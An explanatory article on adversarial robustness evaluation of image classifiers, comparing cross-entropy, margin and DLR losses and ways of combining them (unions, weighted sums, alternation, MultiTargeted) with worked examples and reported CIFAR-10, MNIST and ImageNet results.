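# Multi-objective adversarial attacks: do combined loss functions reveal hidden weaknesses?

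## What is an adversarial attack, and what does its loss function do?

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The classic target is an image classifier. The attack starts with a photograph that the model labels correctly and changes the pixels, by amounts a person would hardly notice, until the model labels it as something else. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness. Since then, researchers have used attacks largely to measure how well a model withstands tampering, by counting how often it fails.

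A loss function guides the search by turning the model's output into a single number that the attack tries to increase. Several loss functions are in common use, and none works best on every model. A multi-objective attack uses more than one to try to find errors that any single loss would miss. Whether this works depends on details that are easy to leave vague, starting with what the attacker is allowed to do.

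### The threat model

An adversarial example is an input changed within set limits so that a model gets it wrong. The largest change the attack may make is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three ways of measuring that change, which were widely used at the time and remain standard. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, with each treated as a long list of numbers. L∞ is the largest change to any single number, so an attack with an L∞ budget may alter the whole image as long as no value changes by more than ε.

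Most of the experiments on combined losses use L∞. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the budget is typically 4/255. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it is much larger, at 0.3 of the full range. The budget has to be small for the result to mean anything. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture a uniform grey, which no classifier could classify correctly.

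The attacker also needs some level of access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. Many real attackers lack this access. The usual reason for testing with it anyway, given by Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, is that a white-box attacker is much stronger, which makes the test harsher. Hiding the weights is also weak protection. Carlini and Wagner cite work in which attackers with only query access trained a substitute model, attacked it, and used the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

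The threat model specifies the perturbation budget, the distance measure, the attacker's access to the model and the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

### Why an attack cannot follow the error itself

The attacker wants to maximise the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 if the model errs and 0 if it does not, but this loss cannot guide the attacker's changes to the image. For example, a classifier might give the true class a logit (a raw score, before the model turns it into a probability) of 2.0 and the nearest rival 1.5. A small change to the image might narrow the gap, bringing the logits to 1.8 and 1.6, but the 0-1 loss stays at 0 until the rival overtakes the true class, when it jumps to 1. A gradient measures how steeply a function rises as its input changes, and the gradient of the 0-1 loss is zero everywhere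 except at the jump, where it does not exist.

Attackers therefore use a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that they maximise in place of the 0-1 loss. A surrogate can rise without bringing the model any closer to an error. The most common surrogate is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. Suppose one altered image gets probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, with the true class first, and another gets 0.48, 0.52 and 0. The model classifies the first image correctly and misclassifies the second, but the first has the higher cross-entropy (1.02 against 0.73). An attack that ranked candidates by cross-entropy alone would keep the first image and discard the second.

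Careful implementations avoid discarding errors that the search has already found. In the procedure described by Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, the attack searches by increasing the surrogate loss but can use the 0-1 loss to choose which point to keep. This doesn't help it find errors that lie in directions where the surrogate never leads the search.

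Carlini and Wagner compared seven differentiable loss functions for finding the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label, and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. On MNIST, with the target label picked at random, the average L2 change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with a margin between logits. Part of that gap came from how they combined the loss with the size of the change. They added the two with a fixed weight, but the gradient of cross-entropy varied so much (from about a millionth near the clean image to about a half at the nearest adversarial example) that no single weight suited the whole search. An attack that fixes the maximum size of the change in advance doesn't need this weight. For such attacks, Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin do about equally well on most models, with the margin slightly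 ahead in some cases.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard way to climb a surrogate is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The steps go uphill, so it is really ascent, but the name has stuck.) In the L∞ case, one step is

```
x_new = project( x + step_size × sign( gradient of the loss at x ) )
```

The attacker first runs the current image through the network and computes the loss. A backward pass then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising each colour value would raise the loss, and how steeply. Training uses nearly the same calculation to adjust the weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

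Next, the attack keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every colour value by the same amount, up or down. An L∞ budget limits the change to each value separately, so moving a value that matters little doesn't reduce how far the attack can move the others. Finally, projection pulls the image back inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 and an ε of 8 when they trained their CIFAR-10 network. If a colour value began at 100 and has reached 107, an upward step would take it to 109, and projection would return it to 108.

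The attack repeats this for a set number of steps, often from several random starting points, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images per dataset, and the final cross-entropy values were tightly bunched, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would find significantly better peaks than PGD does. This was reasonable given their evidence, but that evidence was about the height of cross-entropy peaks. As the probabilities above show, the model can classify an input correctly at a higher cross-entropy than one it misclassifies.

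*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adds momentum, so that each update keeps part of the direction of the previous one. APGD also sets its own step size, starting at 2ε. If progress has stalled at a preset checkpoint, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.

### Three standard losses

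Write z_y for the logit of the true class, z_wrong for the largest logit among the other classes, and z_(1) and z_(3) for the largest and third-largest logits overall. The three losses that most papers use are then

```
cross-entropy = −log(probability of the true class)
              = −z_y + log( sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j )

margin        = z_wrong − z_y

DLR           = (z_wrong − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))
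```

The margin loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's experiments, and many papers call it the CW loss. Unlike cross-entropy, it is positive when the model is wrong and negative when the model is right. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by a second gap between logits.

A small example shows the reason for the division. Suppose the logits are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, with the true class first. Doubling them all doesn't change the prediction, because the order of the classes stays the same.

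| Loss | Logits (2.0, 1.5, 0.5) | Logits (4.0, 3.0, 1.0) | Gradient on the three original logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.604 | 0.349 | −0.45, +0.33, +0.12 |
| Margin | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1, +1, 0 |
| DLR | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.44, +0.67, −0.22 |

Only DLR is unaffected by the scale of the logits, and cross-entropy is affected most. Multiplying the original logits by ten reduces cross-entropy to 0.0067, and its gradient becomes similarly small. At larger scales, the probability of the true class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the released model's gradient was zero, and PGD on cross-entropy barely lowered its accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions, was enough to give a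 much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Rescaling the logits affects the margin loss less than it appears from the table. Doubling the logits doubles the loss's gradient everywhere but doesn't change its signs, so PGD with sign steps follows the same path. Only an extreme rescaling would cause problems.

The last column matters more for combining losses. All three losses push the true class's score down and its strongest rival's up, but they differ on the third class. Cross-entropy pushes its score up, the margin loss doesn't push it either way, and DLR pushes it down. These gradients pass back through the network to the pixels, so attacks on the same image with the same budget can produce different perturbed images depending on the loss. With ten or a thousand classes, the losses can differ on many more scores.

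### Robust accuracy and its bias

The resulting score, robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack, for a given norm and ε. Some newer work prefers an equivalent definition: the share of inputs for which the smallest change that fools the model is larger than ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to draw the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε from one set of attacks.

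Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model has an error within the budget, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none, because the attack may have missed it. A weak attack therefore makes the model look more robust than it is. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them. For this reason, researchers commonly use fixed suites of attacks such as AutoAttack, which supplies the rankings on the RobustBench leaderboard.

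The bias can be large. One CIFAR-10 network in Mądry and colleagues' experiments classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack called FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a larger gap for a small MNIST network trained on FGSM examples, which scored 98.1% under FGSM and 13.0% under PGD.

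Those gaps come from taking more steps, but changing the loss can have as large an effect. Croce and Hein tested one defence that kept 89.48% robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 0.49% under APGD with the DLR loss and a few restarts. Cross-entropy was a terrible choice for that model, but the result is limited evidence for combining losses, because DLR by itself would have exposed the problem.

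Occasionally someone can prove that no attack within the budget will succeed on certain inputs, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy to compare with the upper bound from attacks. Croce and Hein's collection includes one MNIST model with a proven lower bound of 93.32%. Their full suite of attacks left it with 93.96% accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. For most models no comparable proof exists, and the only way to tighten the estimate is to try stronger or different attacks.

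Many papers report an attack success rate, but the definition varies. Some authors count only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Others, including Antoniou and colleagues, use 100 minus robust accuracy, which also counts the model's ordinary mistakes as successes. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) evidently uses the second definition. Its best success rate on one CIFAR-10 network is 42.23%, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 57.77%, close to the 57.74% that Antoniou and colleagues measured on that network with their own attack. Among the images that the network classified correctly before the attack (89.02% of the total), the success rate would be about 35%.

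### Four ways to use several losses

There are four main ways to use two or more surrogate losses. The simplest is a union of attacks, which runs a separate attack with each loss, starting from the clean input, and counts the input as broken if any attack succeeds.

```
broken = any( model_errs( PGD(x, loss=L) ) for L in losses )
```

Suppose that on 100 images, an attack using cross-entropy breaks 40 and one using the margin loss breaks 42, with 35 in common. Robust accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 58% under the second. Their union breaks 47 images, so robust accuracy falls to 53%. Two attacks with nearly the same score can therefore still be worth running together if they succeed on different images. A union is never weaker than its strongest member, provided that each member gets its full number of steps. But comparing such a union with a single run is unfair, because two runs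 of 100 steps take twice as much compute as one. Antoniou and colleagues therefore gave each loss 50 steps when they compared a union with a single 100-step run.

A union of attacks can also use many variants of one loss. Gowal and colleagues used the logit of one wrong class minus the logit of the true class as the surrogate loss for each restart, cycling through the wrong classes across restarts.

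The second method is a weighted sum, which blends the losses into one and runs a single attack on the total.

```
x_adv = PGD( x, loss = w × L1 + (1 − w) × L2 )
```

The attacker has to choose w, and the losses are on different scales. If we multiply the logits from the worked example by ten, the gradient of the margin loss with respect to the true logit is about 150 times as large as that of cross-entropy. An equal-weight sum of the two would then behave almost the same as the margin loss alone.

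Alternation avoids the weights by changing the loss partway through a run and carrying on from the point reached.

```
for t in 1..T:  x_adv = PGD_step( x_adv, loss = L1 if t <= T/2 else L2 )
```

Using more losses splits the run into more stages, each of them shorter if the total length stays fixed. The budget still limits the distance from the original image, so the second stage can't move the image any further from the original than the first could. The second stage starts from the image produced by the first stage, whereas a union would start again from the clean image.

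The fourth method is joint optimisation of a set of examples. Instead of one altered image, the attack maintains several and improves them together.

```
maximise over x_1..x_K:  min over losses i of ( max over k of L_i(x_k) )
```

This objective first finds the highest value that any image in the set reaches on each loss. It then picks the loss where that value is lowest and tries to raise it. The images can therefore specialise, with one covering cross-entropy while another covers DLR. This formulation comes from Guo and colleagues, who replace "max" and "min" with smooth approximations so that gradients exist everywhere. In their main experiments, up to five images cover eight losses. If the set contains only one image, that image has to do tolerably well on every loss at once. The theory of such compromises centres on Pareto optimality, where no objective can improve without another getting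 worse.

### Two meanings of "multi-objective"

All four methods use their losses to pursue the same goal, which is to make one model give one input a wrong label. An attack that does this succeeds regardless of which surrogate loss it used, even if its cross-entropy value is poor.

Researchers also use "multi-objective" for attacks with several distinct goals. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) describes three standard cases: fooling every model in a group with one altered image, finding a single perturbation that works on many different images, and finding one that still works after rotation or a change of lighting. It gives each model in the group a weight that reflects how hard that model is to attack. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) treats each model, image or transformation in the same three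 cases as a task with its own test of success. Other goals conflict with the attack itself, as when an attacker wants both a confident error and a small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's sum of distance and loss was already a compromise of that kind.

Both senses can use a weighted sum or a worst-case objective, but they define success differently, which affects how useful it is to take the union of separate attacks' results. When the goal is to fool one model, an image counts as broken if cross-entropy succeeds where the margin loss fails. But when the goal is to fool two models with the same image, finding one perturbation that fools model A and another that fools model B still doesn't give the attacker an image that fools both.

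## Can several losses find an error that one loss could not?

Several losses can find errors that one of them missed, although a perfect search would need only the margin loss. The model and the perturbation budget determine which errors exist, and a search that always reached the highest value of the margin loss would find an error for every image that has one. But real searches often stop short of the highest value, and some losses are highest at an input the model classifies correctly, even when there is an error within the budget.

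### A perfect search needs only the margin loss

The margin loss is positive exactly when a wrong class outscores the true one. (A tie gives zero, and papers differ on whether a tie counts as an error.) Suppose an attacker could find the image with the highest margin among all those the budget allows. If that margin is positive, the image is an adversarial example. If it is negative, every allowed image has a negative margin and the model classifies them all correctly. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) prove this for any classifier in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*.

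A perfect attack on the margin would therefore break every image that any other attack, or even a union of fifty attacks, could break. The same is true of DLR, because dividing the margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign. It is also true of the probability margin, which *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines as the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class. Perfect attacks on these three losses would all give the same robust accuracy.

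Real attacks search imperfectly, so the number of errors they find can depend on the loss even when a perfect search would find the same errors with each. Xie and colleagues ran PGD and APGD on 29 leading models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The probability margin gave robust accuracies 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points lower than the strongest of cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR. On one ImageNet network, PGD left 49.80% accuracy with the logit margin and 48.28% with the probability margin. Those two losses have the same sign at every image, so the whole gap comes from the search, and a better optimiser could have found the extra errors with the logit margin.

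### Cross-entropy can mislead even a perfect search

Cross-entropy has no such link to errors. As the earlier pair of altered images showed, it can be higher for a correct prediction than for an error, so even a perfect search for its maximum can miss an error. Suppose a classifier has three classes. Among the images an attacker can reach, A has the highest cross-entropy of those classified correctly, and B has the highest of those misclassified.

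| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, true class first | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.54, 0.01 |
| Prediction | Correct | Wrong |
| Cross-entropy | 0.916 | 0.799 |
| Margin | −0.288 | +0.182 |
| DLR | −1.000 | +0.046 |

A perfect search on cross-entropy would end at A, and no number of extra steps or restarts would change where the maximum is.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. The prediction must be right if that probability is above one half, and wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. In between, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes, which cross-entropy doesn't measure. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) shows that cross-entropy can approach log K on correctly classified points and can be as low as log 2 on errors. With ten classes, any value between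 0.69 and 2.30 is therefore ambiguous, and with 1,000 classes the range extends to 6.91. With two classes the range disappears, because cross-entropy then ranks every pair of images the same way as the margin.

Robey and colleagues also give an example in which an attack that finds the highest possible cross-entropy still misses an error. The classifier takes a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the attacker may move the clean input (0, −1) a straight-line distance of up to 0.8. The three logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, with the true class first, so they start at 1, 0 and 0. The highest cross-entropy within the budget is at (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still right. A diagonal move of the same length reaches (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The classifier wrongly predicts the third class there, but cross-entropy is lower (0.92 against 0.97).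 Gradient ascent from the clean input goes straight to the first point without passing through an error, so checking the prediction at every step wouldn't help.

That failure depends partly on the norm. With an L∞ budget of 0.8, the attacker could change both numbers by the full 0.8, and the network would misclassify the point with the highest cross-entropy. But the same failure could occur under any norm if a network gave scores like those of A and B.

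This matters much more for some models than for others. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, one ImageNet network kept 67.55% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 59.79% with the margin loss. For another network, the figures were 59.47% and 59.31%. Weak gradients may cause part of the larger gap, since these figures can't distinguish a loss whose maximum is in the wrong place from one whose maximum is hard to reach.

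### Adding the margin to cross-entropy

A weighted sum of cross-entropy and the margin finds the error only if the margin gets enough weight. Let w be the weight on cross-entropy and 1 − w the weight on the margin. At w = 0.5, image A scores 0.314 and image B scores 0.490, so a perfect search picks B and finds the error. At w = 0.9, A scores 0.796 and B scores 0.737, so the search picks A and misses it. The two scores are equal at about w = 0.80.

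The threshold varies between pairs of images, and with three or more classes no positive weight on cross-entropy is safe for every pair. One image might be barely correct, with nearly equal probabilities for all classes, while another is barely wrong, with only two classes having substantial probability. Their margins can be arbitrarily close while their cross-entropies stay well apart, so even a small weight on cross-entropy can give the correctly classified image the higher total.

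The two losses are more closely related than the example suggests. *MMA Training* (2018) replaces the maximum in the margin with a smooth version that includes all the wrong classes, and shows that the gradient is then proportional to that of cross-entropy. In effect, cross-entropy compares the true class with all the wrong classes combined. The wrong classes have a combined probability of 0.60 at A and 0.55 at B, so cross-entropy is higher at A, even though neither wrong class there is more probable than the true class.

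The margin is the sum of two cross-entropy terms, as Xie and colleagues point out. One is the negative log probability of the true class, and the other is the log probability of the strongest wrong class. For B these are 0.799 and −0.616, which add up to 0.182. The gradient of their probability margin combines the gradients of the same two terms, weighted by the current probabilities of the two classes, so their relative weight changes during the attack. Whether an attack uses one loss or two is therefore partly a matter of notation. The more useful questions are whether the function it maximizes is positive exactly at the errors, and how easily gradient ascent can maximize it.

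### The same mismatch in training and in comparing models

Cross-entropy became the standard loss because it suits training. It is at least log 2 on every misclassified example, so driving its average towards zero also forces the error rate down. An attacker wants to raise the error, but raising an upper bound on the error may not raise the error itself. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* restates this argument, which Robey and colleagues used to propose that the trainer should minimise cross-entropy while the attacker maximises the margin.

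Most of the later theory is about training, and specifically whether minimizing the worst-case surrogate loss also minimizes the worst-case error rate. A loss with this property is called consistent. Many convex losses are consistent in ordinary two-class problems, but Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss is consistent for every data distribution once an adversary can move the inputs. The problem arises at inputs for which both labels are equally likely. A convex loss allows scores there to vary slightly above and below zero, so the classifier's answer can change within the attacker's budget. The attacker can then cause an error whichever label is true.

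This objection to convex losses is weaker than it first appears. According to *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), under reasonable assumptions, a convex loss is consistent for a particular distribution exactly when the best possible robust classifier is unique. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes the known counterexample as fairly atypical (both classes are uniformly distributed over the same ball) and proves how fast the error falls when consistency holds. However, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) finds that the convex losses in common use have no useful guarantee of a related kind for most sets of models used in practice. It does prove guarantees for a clipped version of the margin, for linear models and networks with one hidden layer.

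These theorems are about which model training produces. They have little bearing on attacks on a finished model, especially because they cover two-class problems, where the same image maximizes both cross-entropy and the margin.

The highest margin for an image shows whether that image has an error (a positive margin means it does), but the average of these values is a bad way to compare models. Suppose one model's highest margin is +0.01 on 99 images and −100 on one. It fails on 99% of the images, and its average is −0.99. A second model with −0.1 on every image never fails, but its average is higher, so it looks worse by that measure. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur with cross-entropy, the margin and DLR, and that the only losses that always rank models by robust accuracy are rescaled versions of the 0-1 loss, with at most a constant added for each label. They also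 found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and the error rate rank in opposite orders. An evaluator should therefore use surrogate losses to search for errors and compare models by the number of errors found.

### One loss for each wrong class

The margin is positive when the model misclassifies an input, but it can still be hard to maximize. At each step, the attack targets whichever wrong class has the highest logit, and that may be a class that no allowed perturbation can make the model predict. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by cycling through the wrong classes, a method they call MultiTargeted. With C classes, each run maximizes one of the C − 1 differences between a wrong class's logit and the true class's logit. The margin is the largest of these differences.

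Their simplest example is a linear classifier with one input number and three classes. The following numbers reproduce it. The true class is 0, the clean input is x = 0, and the attacker may choose any x from −1 to 1.

```
z_1 − z_0 =  x − 1.2
z_2 − z_0 = −1.5x − 1.2
```

Class 1 never scores higher than the true class, since its best difference is −0.2 at x = 1, but class 2 does, with a difference of +0.3 at x = −1. The margin is the larger of the two lines, so it forms a V with its lowest point at x = 0. An attack on the margin fails if it starts to the right of zero, because it climbs to x = 1, and succeeds if it starts to the left. With two random starts, it succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted also uses two runs, one for each wrong class, and always succeeds, because the line for class 2 rises towards the error from every starting point.

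In Gowal and colleagues' second version, the bottom of the V is near the left edge, and ordinary PGD with two restarts then succeeds only 25% of the time. Each start therefore has about a 13% chance of success, so even ten would succeed only about 76% of the time.

To see how common this is, Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a million random linear classifiers, counting only inputs for which an error existed. With three classes and two restarts, PGD found an error in 96.16% of cases. It always succeeded when allowed perturbations could change the prediction to either wrong class, but only 92.39% of the time when they could reach just one. With more classes, PGD again did worse when few wrong classes were reachable. Gowal and colleagues call a small number of reachable classes the hallmark of a good classifier, so PGD would miss errors more often on the models that people most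 want to test.

Their first theorem is that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack on a linear model, given at least C − 1 restarts and a convex set of allowed inputs (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). Each logit difference is linear, so it has no false peaks and gradient ascent reaches its highest value from any start. The largest of the C − 1 results is the highest margin within the budget. The margin itself joins several slopes, as in the V above, so gradient ascent on it can end at the wrong peak. The second theorem extends the result to any network that is linear within the budget.

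Robey and colleagues note that Gowal and colleagues' result covers only linear models, while their own proposition covers all models. But their proposition shows only that the image with the highest margin determines whether an error exists, not that an attack can find that image. Gowal and colleagues show that gradient ascent does find it for linear models, where the search cannot get stuck.

Outside that case, neither method is always better. Gowal and colleagues constructed two examples, each with two input numbers and a nonconvex set of allowed inputs. In the first, an attack using the margin reaches the error from more starting points than one using the separate differences. The second shifts the input slightly, which reverses the result. Norm budgets allow a convex set of inputs, but a nonlinear network can turn it into a nonconvex set of logits, so an attack on a real network may face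 either situation.

### What happened on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues compared three attacks on well-known robust networks: ordinary PGD, MultiTargeted, and a version of MultiTargeted that adds the margin to its list of losses. They tuned PGD by searching over optimisers, step sizes and losses, but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed, so the comparison, if anything, favours PGD. The last column below is the union of all three attacks. The third network used TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness.

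| Robust accuracy (%) | PGD | MultiTargeted | MultiTargeted plus margin | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21 | 88.43 | 88.36 | 88.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51 | 44.05 | 44.03 | 44.03 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70 | 53.07 | 53.07 | 53.05 |

PGD and MultiTargeted used the same total number of steps. On test sets of 10,000 images each, MultiTargeted broke 46 more images than PGD on one CIFAR-10 network and 63 more on the other, but 22 fewer on MNIST. Together, the attacks broke three more images than the best single attack on MNIST, two more on one CIFAR-10 network, and no more on the other.

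Those gains from running all the attacks are tiny. But the searches were extremely long, with up to 1.8 million steps per image on MNIST and 180,000 on CIFAR-10 for each of the first two attacks. Shorter searches miss more errors, so combining the results of several attacks could add more.

Gowal and colleagues attribute the different results across datasets to how close the networks are to linear. They measured this by collecting gradients at random points around test images and checking whether the gradients lay mostly along a few directions, as they would for a linear model. The CIFAR-10 networks were closer to linear than the MNIST ones. Among three MNIST networks, the smallest was the closest to linear and the only one on which MultiTargeted beat PGD with equal compute, reducing robust accuracy to 73.56% compared with PGD's 74.13%. This is consistent with the theorems, but three networks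 are too few to test them well.

The choice of loss also changed a comparison between defences. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, a network with "denoising" layers appeared more robust than a standard one under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. A better search on the margin could also have found the errors that PGD missed, but an evaluator who relied on PGD would have credited the denoising layers with a benefit that they didn't provide against MultiTargeted.

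Robey and colleagues later tested almost the same idea with a different optimiser. Their attack, BETA, takes 30 steps for each wrong class, with no restarts. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, it came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, and was about five times faster on average. This is consistent with the margin argument, which implies that a good search using only the margin, run separately for each wrong class, can find most of what a varied suite of attacks finds.

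### What each way of combining guarantees

Because no real search is perfect, an attack that combines losses can be weaker than one that uses a single loss. An attacker can rule this out only by running a full-length search with each loss separately and counting every error that any of them finds.

| Method | With real searches | With perfect searches, if the margin is one of the losses |
|---|---|---|
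| Union, full-length runs | At least as strong as every member | Finds every error |
| Union, total length split between runs | No guarantee | Finds every error |
| Weighted sum | No guarantee | Finds every error if all the losses share the margin's sign |
| Alternation | No guarantee | Finds every error if the attack keeps errors from every stage |

The members of a full-length union must be the same runs that the attacker would otherwise have used alone, with the same random starts and number of steps.

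Splitting a fixed number of steps removes the guarantee, because each loss gets a shorter search. MultiTargeted has this problem when it divides its steps among the wrong classes, as Antoniou and colleagues describe. With 100 steps and nine wrong classes, each class gets 11 steps. On one MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained, PGD reduced accuracy to 91.98%, while MultiTargeted reduced it to 92.96% with the same total number of steps. With nine times as many restarts, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 92.05%, still slightly higher than PGD's result.

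On ImageNet, targeting every wrong class would take 999 runs per image, so Gowal and colleagues also allow the attack to target only the wrong classes with the highest logits. This worked well in their experiments, but the theorems no longer apply, because an omitted class may be the only one whose logit can exceed that of the correct class.

A weighted sum is a new function with its own peaks, so a real search on it can get stuck where a search on one of its parts would have succeeded. A perfect search, which always finds the highest point, can still miss an error if the sum includes a loss like cross-entropy. If the sum contains only the margin, DLR and the probability margin, with positive weights, it is positive exactly at the errors, so its highest point is an error whenever the margin's is. Guo and colleagues' joint search over a set of images also climbs a different function, so it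 isn't guaranteed to do as well as separate searches on the members of the set.

Alternating between losses can fail because each stage starts where the previous one ended. In the one-dimensional example, if the first stage ends at x = 1, the margin stage stays stuck there, while a fresh random start would have had an even chance of success. Starting from the previous endpoint can also help. If the first loss has stalled at a local maximum and the second still slopes upwards there, switching losses lets the search continue, and it may reach an error that neither loss would have reached from the original starting point.

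## Does mixing or alternating losses within one run make an attack stronger?

Alternating between cross-entropy and margin loss makes an attack stronger than using either one for every step, typically lowering robust accuracy by about one more percentage point. Adding the two losses with fixed weights works much less reliably. However, at least one newer loss does nearly as well on its own as alternation does, so the gain may come more from faults in the standard losses than from a need for several losses.

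### How alternation escapes a dead end

Antoniou and colleagues give each loss an equal share of the steps. With 100 steps and two losses, the attack maximizes cross-entropy for 50 steps, then starts from the resulting image and maximizes the margin loss for another 50. The step size stays the same throughout.

They illustrate the idea with a linear classifier that has two input numbers and three classes:

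```
z_1 =  0.30 x_1 − 0.30 x_2     (true class)
z_2 =  1.00 x_1 − 0.01 x_2
z_3 = −0.25 x_1 + 0.75 x_2
```

The clean input is (−0.45, −0.80), and the attacker may move it up to a fixed straight-line distance. The paper sets this limit at 0.4, but with these weights the nearest misclassified point is about 0.5 away, so no attack could succeed. The table below uses a limit of 0.6, which makes the example work as the paper describes.

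| Where the attack ends | z_2 − z_1 | z_3 − z_1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | −0.55 | −0.59 | Correct |
| Margin only | −0.09 | −0.66 | Correct |
| Cross-entropy only | −0.41 | +0.07 | Wrong |
| Cross-entropy, then margin | −0.59 | +0.12 | Wrong |

At the clean input, class 2 scores slightly higher than class 3, so the margin-loss attack moves towards class 2, which it can't reach within the budget. Moving that way also lowers class 3's score relative to the true class, so the attack never changes target and gets stuck. Cross-entropy raises the scores of both wrong classes at once, and class 3's score rises faster. By the time the alternating attack switches to the margin loss, class 3 is the higher-scoring wrong class, so the attack moves straight towards it.

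Cross-entropy alone would have found this error, so the example only shows that alternating losses protects an attacker against picking the wrong one. Testing whether alternation can beat each loss used alone requires real networks.

### Results on 25 robust models

Antoniou and colleagues tested 25 robust models from RobustBench: 15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and four for ImageNet. Every attack started from the clean image and took 100 steps of size ε/4 with no restarts. Starting from the clean image removes any randomness from the comparison.

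Cross-entropy followed by the margin loss and cross-entropy followed by DLR each beat both of their component losses on all 25 models. The table shows how many percentage points lower robust accuracy was, on average, than under the better of the two component losses.

| | Cross-entropy, then margin | Cross-entropy, then DLR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet | 2.1 | 2.3 |

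The unrounded CIFAR-10 figures are 1.05 and 1.39. The second is higher mostly because it is measured against DLR, a weaker loss. The two alternating attacks ended within 0.03 points of each other on average. Cross-entropy followed by DLR gained about 1.09 points over the best of all three single losses, or roughly 109 more successful attacks per 10,000 images.

Alternating losses helped more when the two were about equally strong. On the six CIFAR-10 models where cross-entropy and the margin gave robust accuracies within a point of each other, alternating them lowered robust accuracy by 1.06 to 2.06 points compared with the better single loss. On the four where they were more than two points apart, the drop was 0.43 to 0.74 points. This makes sense because a much weaker loss has less to contribute. But alternating still helps a lot when an attacker doesn't know which loss suits a model. One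 ResNet-18 had 56.00% robust accuracy under cross-entropy, 51.88% under the margin and 51.45% under alternation, so using cross-entropy alone would have overstated its robustness by more than four points.

Adding DLR as a third stage had an average effect of less than 0.01 points on CIFAR-10, compared with cross-entropy followed by DLR. Pairing the margin loss with DLR also made little difference, changing robust accuracy across the 25 models by between −0.06 and +0.04 points relative to the better of the two losses alone. Margin and DLR are so similar that a search stuck on one will usually be stuck on the other.

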